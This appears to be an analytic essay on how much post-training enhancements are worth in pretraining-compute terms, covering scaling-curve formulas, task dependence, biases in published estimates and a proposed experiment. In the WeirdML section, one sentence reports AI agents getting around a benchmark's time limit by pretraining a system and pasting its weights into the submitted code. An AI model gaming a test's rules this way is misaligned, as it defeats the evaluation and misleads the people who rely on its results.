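R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute used for it, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model reaches half of its possible improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B equal to 1, the model gets 50% of the improvement at C_mid, 91% with ten times as much compute and 99% with a hundred times as much. The second tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the first and adds about a fifth as much improvement.

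Khatri and colleagues predicted the result of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its early part. They found that many design choices changed only how fast a model approached its performance ceiling, while some changed the ceiling. A method that looks better in a short run can therefore do worse in a long one. The curve describes one recipe on one kind of problem, and new environments or a better base model could raise the ceiling. But a company that only runs the same training for longer should expect diminishing returns.

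Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, kept the total roughly fixed and varied how they spent it. They divide the compute of a run into three parts:

total = generating solutions + updating the model + scoring solutions

One study trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, adjusting only a small set of added weights. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training reward was highest with about 72% of the compute spent on updates when a simple rule scored the solutions, and with about 44% when a process-supervised reward model did. The reward model had 7 billion parameters, so it used more than twice as much compute to read a token as the 3-billion-parameter model used to write one.

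The allocation mattered much less for accuracy on separate tests. The best runs with each of the five kinds of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4%, on only 500 questions in total, so chance could explain the differences. The more useful result is that two runs with the same total compute can include very different amounts of practice. A developer who leaves out the reward model's share understates how much compute the method uses.

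At the largest companies, scoring and generation both now require more computing resources. Lambert points out that many tasks can't be checked automatically and need a language model to grade them, and that long attempts use a lot of memory. OpenAI said that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. In one Microsoft production run, the median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science, but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering.

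Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and processes a million tokens per attempt. Eight attempts at a single task, plus one round of training on them, would take roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. About 70 such tasks would use as much compute as the whole supervised stage of InstructGPT.

### Which enhancements are still cheap

Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that low costs would let many more people extend the abilities of the best models than could afford to train one. But Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, now says that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming inaccessible in the way pretraining was at the start of 2023. Both the training runs and the recipes have grown. For several 2026 models, developers trained a separate specialist for each field, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distilled all the specialists into one model.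 Lambert has an interest in this claim because he runs an organization that does open research and wants more funding for it, but the compute figures are consistent with his view.

His claim concerns the full process, and most of the individual techniques in the table take no more compute than they did. Prompts and simple scaffolds still need no training. Teaching a model to call a calculator or a browser takes little compute if it only has to learn the format and someone has already collected the examples. Fine-tuning on a small curated dataset also takes little, about seven chip-hours for s1. Verifiers, majority voting and tree search need little compute to set up but a lot to run for a service with many users.

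Reinforcement learning is still affordable for a small model on problems that a program can check. It is expensive for a leading model on tasks that take hours, because each attempt uses a lot of compute and each environment takes a lot of work to build. Outsiders can avoid much of that expense by fine-tuning on the finished model's answers, if its developer shows them enough of its reasoning to train on.

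## Why the gain differs so much between tasks

The same enhancement can have a compute-equivalent gain of 1 on one test and thousands on another. Part of the difference comes from how much the enhancement helps with each task, and the rest comes from how quickly models without it improve on the test as their pretraining compute grows.

### The slope of the curve

On a straight scaling curve, the gain is 10^(Δ/m), where Δ is the number of points the enhancement adds and m is the number of points a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds. A 10-point improvement is therefore a gain of 10 if m is 10, 100 if m is 5, and 100,000 if m is 2.

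A gain of 100 can therefore describe very different results. An enhancement has this gain if it adds 30 points on a test where m is 15, or only 4 points on a test where m is 2. The first enhancement is strong, but the second has a high gain mostly because more pretraining hardly helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues warn about this, and the simplest safeguard is to read each gain alongside the number of points the enhancement added.

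Small errors in the slope, m, also change the estimated gain a great deal. If a researcher estimates m as 4, give or take 2, the compute-equivalent gain for a 10-point improvement has a central estimate of about 300 and a range from 46 to 100,000.

In Wei and colleagues' tests, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM by similar amounts on two benchmarks, 20 points on GSM8K and 18.5 on MAWPS. But the estimated compute-equivalent gain is about 200 on GSM8K and about 10 on MAWPS, because without the prompting, a tenfold increase in compute improves PaLM's score by about 9 points on GSM8K and 18.5 on MAWPS.

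The gain depends on how many points the enhancement adds, as well as on the slope. On StrategyQA, plain PaLM improves by about 11 points per tenfold increase in training compute, close to its rate on GSM8K. But the compute-equivalent gain on StrategyQA is only about 3x, because the written steps added 5 points.

If the curve of score against training compute is flat, no amount of compute reaches the enhanced score and the gain is undefined. If the curve falls, the formula gives a gain below 1 even when the enhancement improves the score, as it did for chain of thought on AQuA. Flat curves may be fairly common. Zhang and colleagues looked for the underlying dimensions along which models' benchmark scores vary and found that only one of them clearly rose with pretraining compute. A test that mostly measures the other dimensions will have a shallow slope, so almost any enhancement that works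 on it will appear to have a very large gain.

### Ceilings and the shape of the curve

A straight line assumes that a point is worth the same amount of compute everywhere on the scale. On an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, each tenfold increase instead multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant, k. If an enhancement multiplies the odds by R, then

CEG = 10^(log R / log k)

The table compares the two for a 10-point improvement. The line rises 10 points per tenfold increase in training compute, and k is 1.5, so both give a compute-equivalent gain of 10 for a model that starts at 50%.

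| Score before and after | Gain, straight line | Gain, S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 10 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 89% to 99% | 10 | about 1.5 million |

An S-shaped curve can also give a lower figure than a straight line. Researchers often fit the line to small models that score near the bottom of a test, where the true curve is still shallow. Extending that line past the point where the curve would steepen overestimates the compute needed to reach a higher score. This probably happened with Minerva's gains on MATH. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the same three plain PaLM scores gives about 200 for fine-tuning and 1,000 with majority voting, instead of the survey's 1,700 and 1,200,000. Three low scores aren't enough to determine which curve is right, but the smaller figures are more plausible.

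The true ceiling may also be below 100%, for instance if the answer key contains errors. Suppose k is 3 and an enhancement raises a score from 90% to 94%. The gain is about 3 if the ceiling is 100%, but about 32 if the ceiling is 95%, because the enhancement has then removed most of the avoidable errors.

If a model already gets the highest possible score on a task without an enhancement, the enhancement can't raise that score. The compute-equivalent gain is then 1, meaning no improvement, even for a technique that would help a lot on harder questions. A result of "no gain" is therefore informative only if the plain model had room to improve.

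### The range for each enhancement

The highest gains in this table are published estimates. Several of the lowest come from scores that the survey did not convert into compute.

| Enhancement | Highest gain | Task | Lowest gain | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning and RLHF | above 3,900 | Human preference | below 1/130 | DROP, without examples |
| Minerva's technical text | 1,700 | MATH | about 1.2 | GSM8K, largest model |
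| LATS scaffold | about 400 | HotpotQA | below 1 | HumanEval, GPT-4 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | about 100 | Science and mathematics tests | about 1 | Short fiction, locating photographs |
| Chain of thought | above 67 | Joining letters | about 0.9 | SVAMP |
| Retrieval (RETRO) | above 43 | Wikitext103 | about 1 | Curation Corpus, LAMBADA |
| Few-shot prompting | above 26 | SuperGLUE | about 1 | PhysicalQA |
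| Toolformer | above 20 | Facts, arithmetic, dates | about 1 | Translation |

The lowest gain in every row is about 1 or less, so none of these enhancements is a general substitute for pretraining. The order of the rows means little, because researchers choose which tests to publish and many of the figures are lower bounds.

The rows also mix models of very different sizes. Davidson and colleagues note that this would bias comparisons if gains grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of such growth from pretraining. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also allows that gains may grow with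 scale but leaves measuring this to future work.

### What makes a task respond

Some of the largest gains are on tasks that require exact calculation or long chains of dependent steps. Extra pretraining adds few points on these tasks, so m is small, while using a calculator or writing out the steps adds many, so Δ is large. On common-sense questions, m tends to be larger and Δ smaller.

The gain also depends on whether the model already has the knowledge a question requires. For example, preference training did not improve factual recall in Tülu 3. Retrieval helped with Wikipedia articles but not with news summaries.

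The gain depends on the model as well as the test. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared eighteen post-training runs from two small base models on up to 1,532 competition problems. Among rarely solved problems, runs from the same base model largely improved on the same ones, but the correlation in improvements between the two base models was only 0.25. Duan also tried to predict the improvements from information available before post-training, such as how often the base model or a larger model solved each problem. This information explained only 30% of the predictable variation for one base model and 24% for the other.

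The gain also depends on how closely the training data resembles the test, as with InstructGPT on human preference and Minerva on MATH. Closer data can raise Δ without changing m, so the gain increases even if the model has learned nothing it could use elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward and repeated sampling needs a way to choose among answers, so both depend partly on whether a program can check the answers. In Epoch AI's estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking budget had a gain four times as high on OTIS Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg suggest that easy checking helps explain why reasoning models improved so much in mathematics and so little at writing fiction. They also mention a counterexample, AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on it, although GPT-4.5 had a reputation for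 good writing and probably took more compute to train.

Even within mathematics, the benchmark with the larger gain varies between models. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while Claude gained more on MATH Level 5. Ho and Berg think reasoning helps more when answers are easy to check, but that it is still hard to predict how much it will help on a given benchmark.

Finally, the rules of a test can change the result. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) subtracts a post-trained model's score from its base model's when both get K attempts:

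tax(K) = base score(K) − post-trained score(K)

The tax was positive for the largest models tested, at almost every number of attempts and on almost every benchmark. If coverage rises with pretraining compute, a positive tax on coverage means the compute-equivalent gain is below 1, even if post-training greatly improves the model's first answer.

Token limits and feedback matter in a similar way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger token budgets helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. The gain from letting models resubmit after feedback also varied by benchmark, as did whether one long attempt or several parallel ones worked better.

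### Three trends that sped up and one that did not

If reasoning training helps some tasks much more than others, progress should have accelerated on some measures and not on others after reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index built from several mathematics tests;
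- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning on unusual data.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It repeatedly fitted the curves to the earlier part of the data and checked how well they predicted the following six months.

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best across the three. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted each measure nearly as well, so the analysis doesn't establish how fast future progress will be.

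Epoch AI dated the change using the best scores over time. The capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, while METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The estimated break in the index comes about five months before o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and Epoch AI claims only a rough match in timing. It also notes that developers were increasing both inference compute and reinforcement learning over the same months, so the trends can't isolate the effect of either.

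A later acceleration is even harder to attribute. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025 and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. nostalgebraist's rival explanation, a later start on large-scale reinforcement learning, remains possible.

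WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fitted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. In each of its 17 tasks, a model writes code that trains a small machine-learning system, for example to recognize a shape from 512 points, many of them noise. The code must finish within 120 seconds on one modest graphics chip. The model gets five submissions, of which the best counts, and sees its test accuracy and any error messages after each of the first four.

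Epoch AI suggests the reason may be that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted settings as unusually restrictive as five attempts without outside tools. A later experiment on the WeirdML site somewhat supports this. Two models attempted the same tasks, but as coding agents that could use up to 20 million tokens per task and run experiments on the training data before submitting. The score of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 rose from 76.4% to 87.9%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 84.9% to 88.3%. The best scores any model has achieved on each task average 92.3%, so GPT-5.5 had much less room to improve than Opus 4.7.

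The agents also got around the time limit on some tasks by training a system in advance and pasting its weights into the submitted code, although this seems to have made little difference to the scores.

The experiment shows that the restrictions hold current models back, but not that they hid an acceleration, because no older models were tested as agents. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

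Reasoning training could have had a compute-equivalent gain above 1 on WeirdML even though the trend stayed steady, because progress might have slowed without it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, by the benchmark's makers, reports that o1-preview and later reasoning models far surpassed the earlier Claude models.

The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

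## How far the published estimates can be trusted

Gains would differ between tasks even if researchers had measured each one perfectly. The published measurements also contain errors, most of which make enhancements look better than they are.

### One paper and its chosen tests

Davidson and colleagues relied on one paper per enhancement, so noise in that paper's scores could push their estimate up or down. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos extended the survey into a forecast for SaferAI, an organization that assesses the risks of AI models. They showed how large this noise can be by finding four papers that put GPT-4's HumanEval score without enhancements at 67, 80, 82 and 87%.

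They also fitted an S-shaped curve to the HumanEval scores of 11 models. On that curve, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 3.2. The difference between 67% and 87% is therefore worth about a tenfold increase in compute, as much as the survey's lower bound for LATS. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 83.8%, higher than all but one of the four GPT-4 scores.

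The choice of tests tends to raise the estimated gains. Researchers may favor tests on which their method does well, and Davidson and colleagues add that researchers are more likely to include a larger plain model when the comparison makes their method look good. This selection affects both which enhancements have estimates and how high those estimates are.

Published estimates of the gain from majority voting differ by a factor of several hundred. In the survey's figures for Minerva, adding voting multiplies the gain on MATH by about 700. Lifland and colleagues estimated that voting gives a gain of 1.4 to 2 times on five other mathematics and science tests. Their slope came from two different model families, LaMDA and PaLM, so their numbers are rough too, but that can't account for the difference.

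Lifland and colleagues tried to correct for this selection by guessing what each enhancement would be worth on an average task.

| Enhancement | Survey's estimate | Guess for an average task |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | above 3,900 | 30 |
| Retrieval (RETRO) | above 43 | 2 |
| Few-shot prompting | above 26 | 26 |
| Verifier | above 26 | 20 |
| Toolformer | above 20 | 7 |
| WebGPT | above 13 | 8 |
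| LATS | above 10 | 20 |
| Chain of thought | above 9 | 3 |
| Process supervision | about 8 | 5 |
| AlphaCode's enhancements | about 6 | 3 |

The guesses are mostly lower, although the one for LATS is higher because it also takes its HotpotQA result into account. Some are probably still too high. The WebGPT guess of 8, for example, comes from assuming a gain of 20 on two of five kinds of task and multiplying 20 by two fifths. But gains are multipliers, so they should be averaged with a geometric mean. A gain of 20 on two kinds of task and 1 (no gain) on the other three then averages 20^(2/5), or about 3.

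### Bounds, families and the balance of training

The survey's summary table lists minimums such as "above 43", which understate the gain, next to point estimates such as "about 8", so readers can't use it to rank the enhancements. The survey is also inconsistent about which figures are minimums. It gives WebGPT's gain as about 13 in the text and above 13 in the table, and AlphaCode's as above 6 in the text and about 6 in the table.

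The same method gives an upper limit on the gain when the larger plain model scores higher than the enhanced one. PaLM scored higher than Minerva on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, for example, and Davidson and colleagues put the gain there below 9. Upper limits are rarer, probably because researchers presenting a new method have little reason to include a plain model that beats it.

Davidson and colleagues say that two of their 13 estimates, those for Orca and Toolformer, compare models from different families. This can bias a gain in either direction, depending on which family gets more from its compute. The Toolformer estimate is biased upward on question answering, where OPT is a weak baseline. The Orca estimate may also be biased upward, because Orca's base model, LLaMA, came out after GPT-3.5, and any improvement in pretraining between the two counts as a gain from fine-tuning. The count of two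 may itself be too low, because it treats GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as one family although OpenAI has not published the design of either.

Training that isn't compute-optimal affects far more of the estimates. The survey's rule of thumb for estimating GPT-4's training data implies that compute-optimal training uses about 24 tokens per parameter. The largest PaLM and GPT-3 models were trained on fewer than two, which inflates the estimated gains for chain of thought, Minerva, few-shot prompting, the GSM8K verifier, WebGPT and InstructGPT.

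Training a small model on too much text causes the opposite error, because its developer could have reached the same score with less compute. The smallest PaLM was trained on about 98 tokens per parameter, and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 230, so the two errors partly cancel in comparisons that use these models. In RETRO's family, even the largest plain model was trained on 56 tokens per parameter, and the smallest on about 2,400. This error alone would probably make RETRO's estimated gain of more than 43 too low.

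Long pretraining can also change the gain. According to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Olmo base model kept improving between 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval. Instruction tuning therefore helped the better base model less. Gains measured on GPT-3 may not hold for small models that developers now train on thousands of tokens per parameter.

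### Weak baselines and extra attempts

Poor prompting of the plain model inflates the estimated gain, because the enhancement gets credit for anything a better prompt would have fixed. This affects InstructGPT's preference figures, Toolformer's arithmetic, the SuperGLUE estimate for few-shot prompting and METR's comparison of GPT-4 with its base model.

Unequal inference budgets affect the results for the verifier, majority voting, LATS, AlphaCode's sampling, chain of thought and reasoning models. The gains are still correct as defined, because the definition ignores inference compute, but they are a poor guide to how good the model is at a fixed inference budget, which they always overstate. A fairer test would let the plain model use the same inference budget for retries or voting.

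The amount of extra inference compute is also uncertain. The survey estimates that LATS uses about 80 times the inference compute of a single answer on HumanEval. Lifland and colleagues counted eight rounds of 21 model calls, or 168 in total, and Zhou and colleagues told them that this sounded right. Lifland and colleagues' forecast is supposed to exclude any enhancement that takes more than 100 times the usual inference compute, so it should leave out both LATS and the verifier.

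### Test questions in the training data

If a fine-tuning set contains test questions, the tuned model can score well from memory, which makes the measured gain too high. If the questions were already in the pretraining data, the untuned model can also answer from memory, which leaves less room for improvement and probably makes the measured gain too low.

Outsiders usually can't tell which has happened. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that most language models have no public statistics on the overlap between training and test data, and that third parties can't measure it without access to the training data. This doubt applies most to the estimates for LATS, Orca and commercial reasoning models. The Minerva and RETRO teams did search for overlap.

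*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check for overlap between training and test data. The check compared all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. It does not cover the base model's pretraining text, which needs a separate search.

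### Practice on the same kind of question

A model can also improve at a test by practicing similar questions, without having seen the ones on the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They show that it can distort comparisons between models, though they don't consider it cheating.

They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, using only models whose pretraining compute they could calculate. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about then begin to describe practices that bring pretraining closer to the tests. Some developers had added instruction data, for example, or rewritten text as questions and answers. Others had chosen their mix of data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers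 then fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the compute level at which scores begin to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

To correct the comparison, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it. They used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead over the older ones shrank to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the older models improved much more.

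To check this explanation, they deliberately created the same kind of lead by fine-tuning copies of the larger of the older models on the practice data for a single pass. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After all the models were trained further on practice data, the lead fell to 0.6 points on both.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models hadn't simply memorized MMLU. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability of following the question. Newer models had no significant lead on either test in this form, but they had a large lead when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. The questions were the same, so the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions.

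A large gain from fine-tuning can therefore come from a small amount of practice. Plain PaLM improved on GSM8K by about 25 points per tenfold increase in compute, and at that rate the 22.3-point lead is a compute-equivalent gain of about 8. This conversion is rough because the rate comes from another model family with different prompts, but 8 is higher than several of the survey's figures. Comparing a tuned model with an unpracticed one can't separate improvement from practice from better mathematics in general.

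The survey's older figures therefore probably overstate how much the same data would improve a current model, which has already had some of this training. An estimated gain can also be too low if the later, larger models in a family have had more of this training, because that makes the scaling curve too steep. This could affect Epoch AI's estimate for o1, which uses GPT models released over several years.

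Fine-tuning both models on the same practice problems before comparing them would be a useful correction to the fine-tuning estimates. Minerva's gain on MATH would probably shrink, since MATH's own training problems improved plain PaLM but not Minerva. The GSM8K verifier estimate doesn't need the correction, because Cobbe and colleagues had already fine-tuned both the small and the large model on the same problems. But a safety evaluator who wants to know what someone could do with a model and some practice data should include the gain from practice. Outsiders also can't apply the correction to models they can't fine-tune.

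### Guessed training compute

The LATS, Orca and reasoning estimates all rely on outside guesses of OpenAI's training compute, which only OpenAI can check. To allow for GPT-4's fine-tuning, Lifland and colleagues offer a second version of their curve that puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁵. That adjustment assumes a tenfold gain from fine-tuning, which is the kind of quantity they set out to measure.

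Recent disclosures suggest that public estimates of training compute can be far off. Kaplan wrote on December 4, 2026 that estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, made the same point that day and acknowledged that publishing compute figures has a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

A gain is a ratio, so errors in the compute estimates distort it only when they differ by model within a family. When the gain is a lower bound, an error in the compute ratio changes the bound by the same factor. For example, the bound for LATS on HumanEval is 10 if GPT-4 took ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, but it is 3.3 if the true ratio is three times smaller and 30 if it is three times larger.

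With a line through two plain models, the effect depends on how far the estimate reaches beyond them. If r is the compute ratio between the two models, g is the difference between their scores and Δ is the improvement from the enhancement, then

CEG = r^(Δ/g)

and a threefold error in r changes the gain by a factor of 3^(Δ/g).

| Estimate | Ratio three times smaller | As published | Ratio three times larger |
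|---|---|---|---|
| Process supervision on MATH (8 points of a 20-point gap) | about 5 | about 8 | about 13 |
| LATS on HumanEval (lower bound) | 3.3 | 10 | 30 |
| LATS on HotpotQA (39 points against a 15-point gap) | about 23 | about 400 | about 6,900 |

The process supervision estimate is the most stable because it lies between two measured scores. The HotpotQA estimate comes from extending the line to more than twice the measured gap, which magnifies any error in the ratio.

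Epoch AI's estimate for o1 could instead be too low. Its last step divides by GPT-4o's training compute, so if the guess for GPT-4o alone were three times too high, and the fitted curve barely moved, the true gain on GPQA Diamond would be about 27 instead of 9.

### The case for using the figures anyway

Davidson and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but argue that many uncertain estimates can be informative when taken together. They conclude that post-training enhancements can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times as much pretraining compute.

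Combining estimates removes errors that point in different directions, such as noisy scores or differences between families, but not errors the estimates share. Favorable tests, weak baselines and extra inference all raise the estimates, so the average of 13 such estimates is also too high. The conclusion is reasonable for favorable tests, but the survey can't establish it for a typical task.

Epoch AI's later central estimate of 10 for reasoning models gives the survey some support, since it falls within the survey's usual range despite coming from a different method and newer models. But it concerns a technique that the survey didn't cover, so it doesn't confirm any of the earlier figures. Where researchers have measured the same technique again, the gain has been lower. The gain from chain of thought fell from above 9 to between 1.2 and 2 on most of the tests in the survey's own appendix,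 and the reruns of LATS on HumanEval imply a gain of about 2 instead of more than 10.

In 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI used a similar argument to defend estimates of pretraining progress. The estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and Ho notes that one of his own papers may overstate the rate by as much as ninefold. But several approaches show the compute needed for a given ability falling severalfold each year, and he doubts this is a coincidence. For post-training, Ho thinks there is too little public data on compute to estimate a trend. His best guess for all training combined is a tenfold improvement per year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

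The forecast by Lifland and colleagues shows what happens when someone tries to estimate such a trend anyway. They first estimated a total gain for each of the survey's five categories, then combined these totals, from largest to smallest:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The parameter M sets how well enhancements combine. At 1 the gains multiply in full, and at 0 only the largest category counts. Lifland and colleagues had almost no data on this, so they chose 0.6 by judgment and thought any value from 0.3 to 0.8 was defensible. Their category totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools.

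| M | Total gain by late 2023 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1,200 | about 4-fold |
| 0.6 | about 46,000 | about 10-fold |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million | about 40-fold |

One guessed constant changes the total by a factor of about 2,000. Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the trend too seriously, and their main conclusion is that forecasting needs experiments.

They also came to think that the compute-equivalent gain itself has "serious flaws". One is flat scaling curves, and another is that "more compute" becomes ambiguous over large factors. Nobody would train a model with 10,000 times as much compute by only adding chips, but once other changes are allowed, it is unclear which of them count as part of the plain model. They add that enhancements must eventually reach a limit. For example, no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming,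 so GPT-2's total gain from enhancements on that task must be less than 10,000. They tentatively recommend that future work focus on changes in scores.

The estimates may also be out of date. In May 2025, Henry Josephson, a guest author for Epoch AI, already called its estimates for techniques such as chain of thought and best-of-n "potentially dated".

### Grading the main estimates

The table shows how each estimate does on four tests. Compute counts as known if the developer published enough information to calculate it. A benchmark counts as independently chosen if someone other than the method's developers picked it to measure the gain.

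| Estimate | Same family | Known compute | Equal inference budget | Independently chosen benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-PaLM, about 2 | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| InstructGPT on human preference, above 3,900 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Minerva on MATH, 1,700 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RETRO on Wikitext103, above 43 | yes | yes | nearly | no |
| Self-written puzzles, above 22 | yes | yes | yes | no |
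| Process supervision on MATH, about 8 | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Few-shot prompting on SuperGLUE, above 26 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Verifier on GSM8K, above 26 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Chain of thought on PaLM, above 9 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Chain of thought on Anthropic's models, mostly 1.2 to 2 | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Toolformer, above 20 | no | yes | partly | no |
| Reasoning training, about 10 | mostly | no | no | yes |
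| Orca, about 10 | no | no | yes | no |
| LATS on HumanEval, above 10 | unclear | no | no | no |

No estimate passes all four tests. The InstructGPT and Minerva estimates pass three and are still the two highest in the table, so using well-matched models does not make an estimate reliable if the benchmark favors the method. The U-PaLM estimate comes closest. It gets a partial grade because it relies on an average over 26 tasks that the model's developers selected, though not obviously to suit the method.

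### An experiment that would do better

Davidson and colleagues call for controlled experiments with one model family, compute-optimal training and benchmarks specified in advance. Josephson's team ran a similar experiment on pretraining methods, using a 165-million-parameter model. Together, three methods cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of about 3.5. But the team used only one model size and measured loss instead of performance on tasks.

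A version for post-training could work like this.

1. Train five base models of the same design, with 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. By the survey's rule of thumb, the smallest would have about 0.8 billion parameters and the largest about 83 billion, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Some enhancements, such as chain of thought, do little for small models, so the range has to reach this far.
2. Have people with no stake in the enhancements choose the benchmarks beforehand. They should include some on which they expect no gain, and publish every result.
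3. Search both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data for test questions.
4. Spend as much effort on prompts for the plain models as on the enhancement. Then test the plain and enhanced models twice, once as they are and once after giving all of them the same practice on the test task.
5. Apply each enhancement at every size, under several fixed inference budgets. The plain model can spend its budget on extra attempts.
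6. Fit one curve to the plain scores and another to the enhanced scores, and report the gain at each size with its margin of error and the change in points.

At the survey's price for GPT-4's training compute, pretraining all five models would cost about $2.8 million. That is a lot for a university but little for a large AI company.

The same models could replace Lifland and colleagues' guessed constant with a measurement. To test whether two enhancements overlap, researchers would run each model with neither, with each one alone, and with both, then calculate

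overlap = gain from both / (gain from A × gain from B)

A result of 1 means the gains multiply in full, and a lower result means they overlap. Five enhancements have 32 possible combinations, so testing them all on the five models would take 160 tests for each benchmark and inference budget.

Agent tasks need a different baseline, since a plain model can't attempt them. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another. A simple loop with two tools, like the one METR used in 2024, would be a reasonable baseline because each of the five models could run it. Their scores would give a scaling curve, and more elaborate scaffolds could be measured against it.
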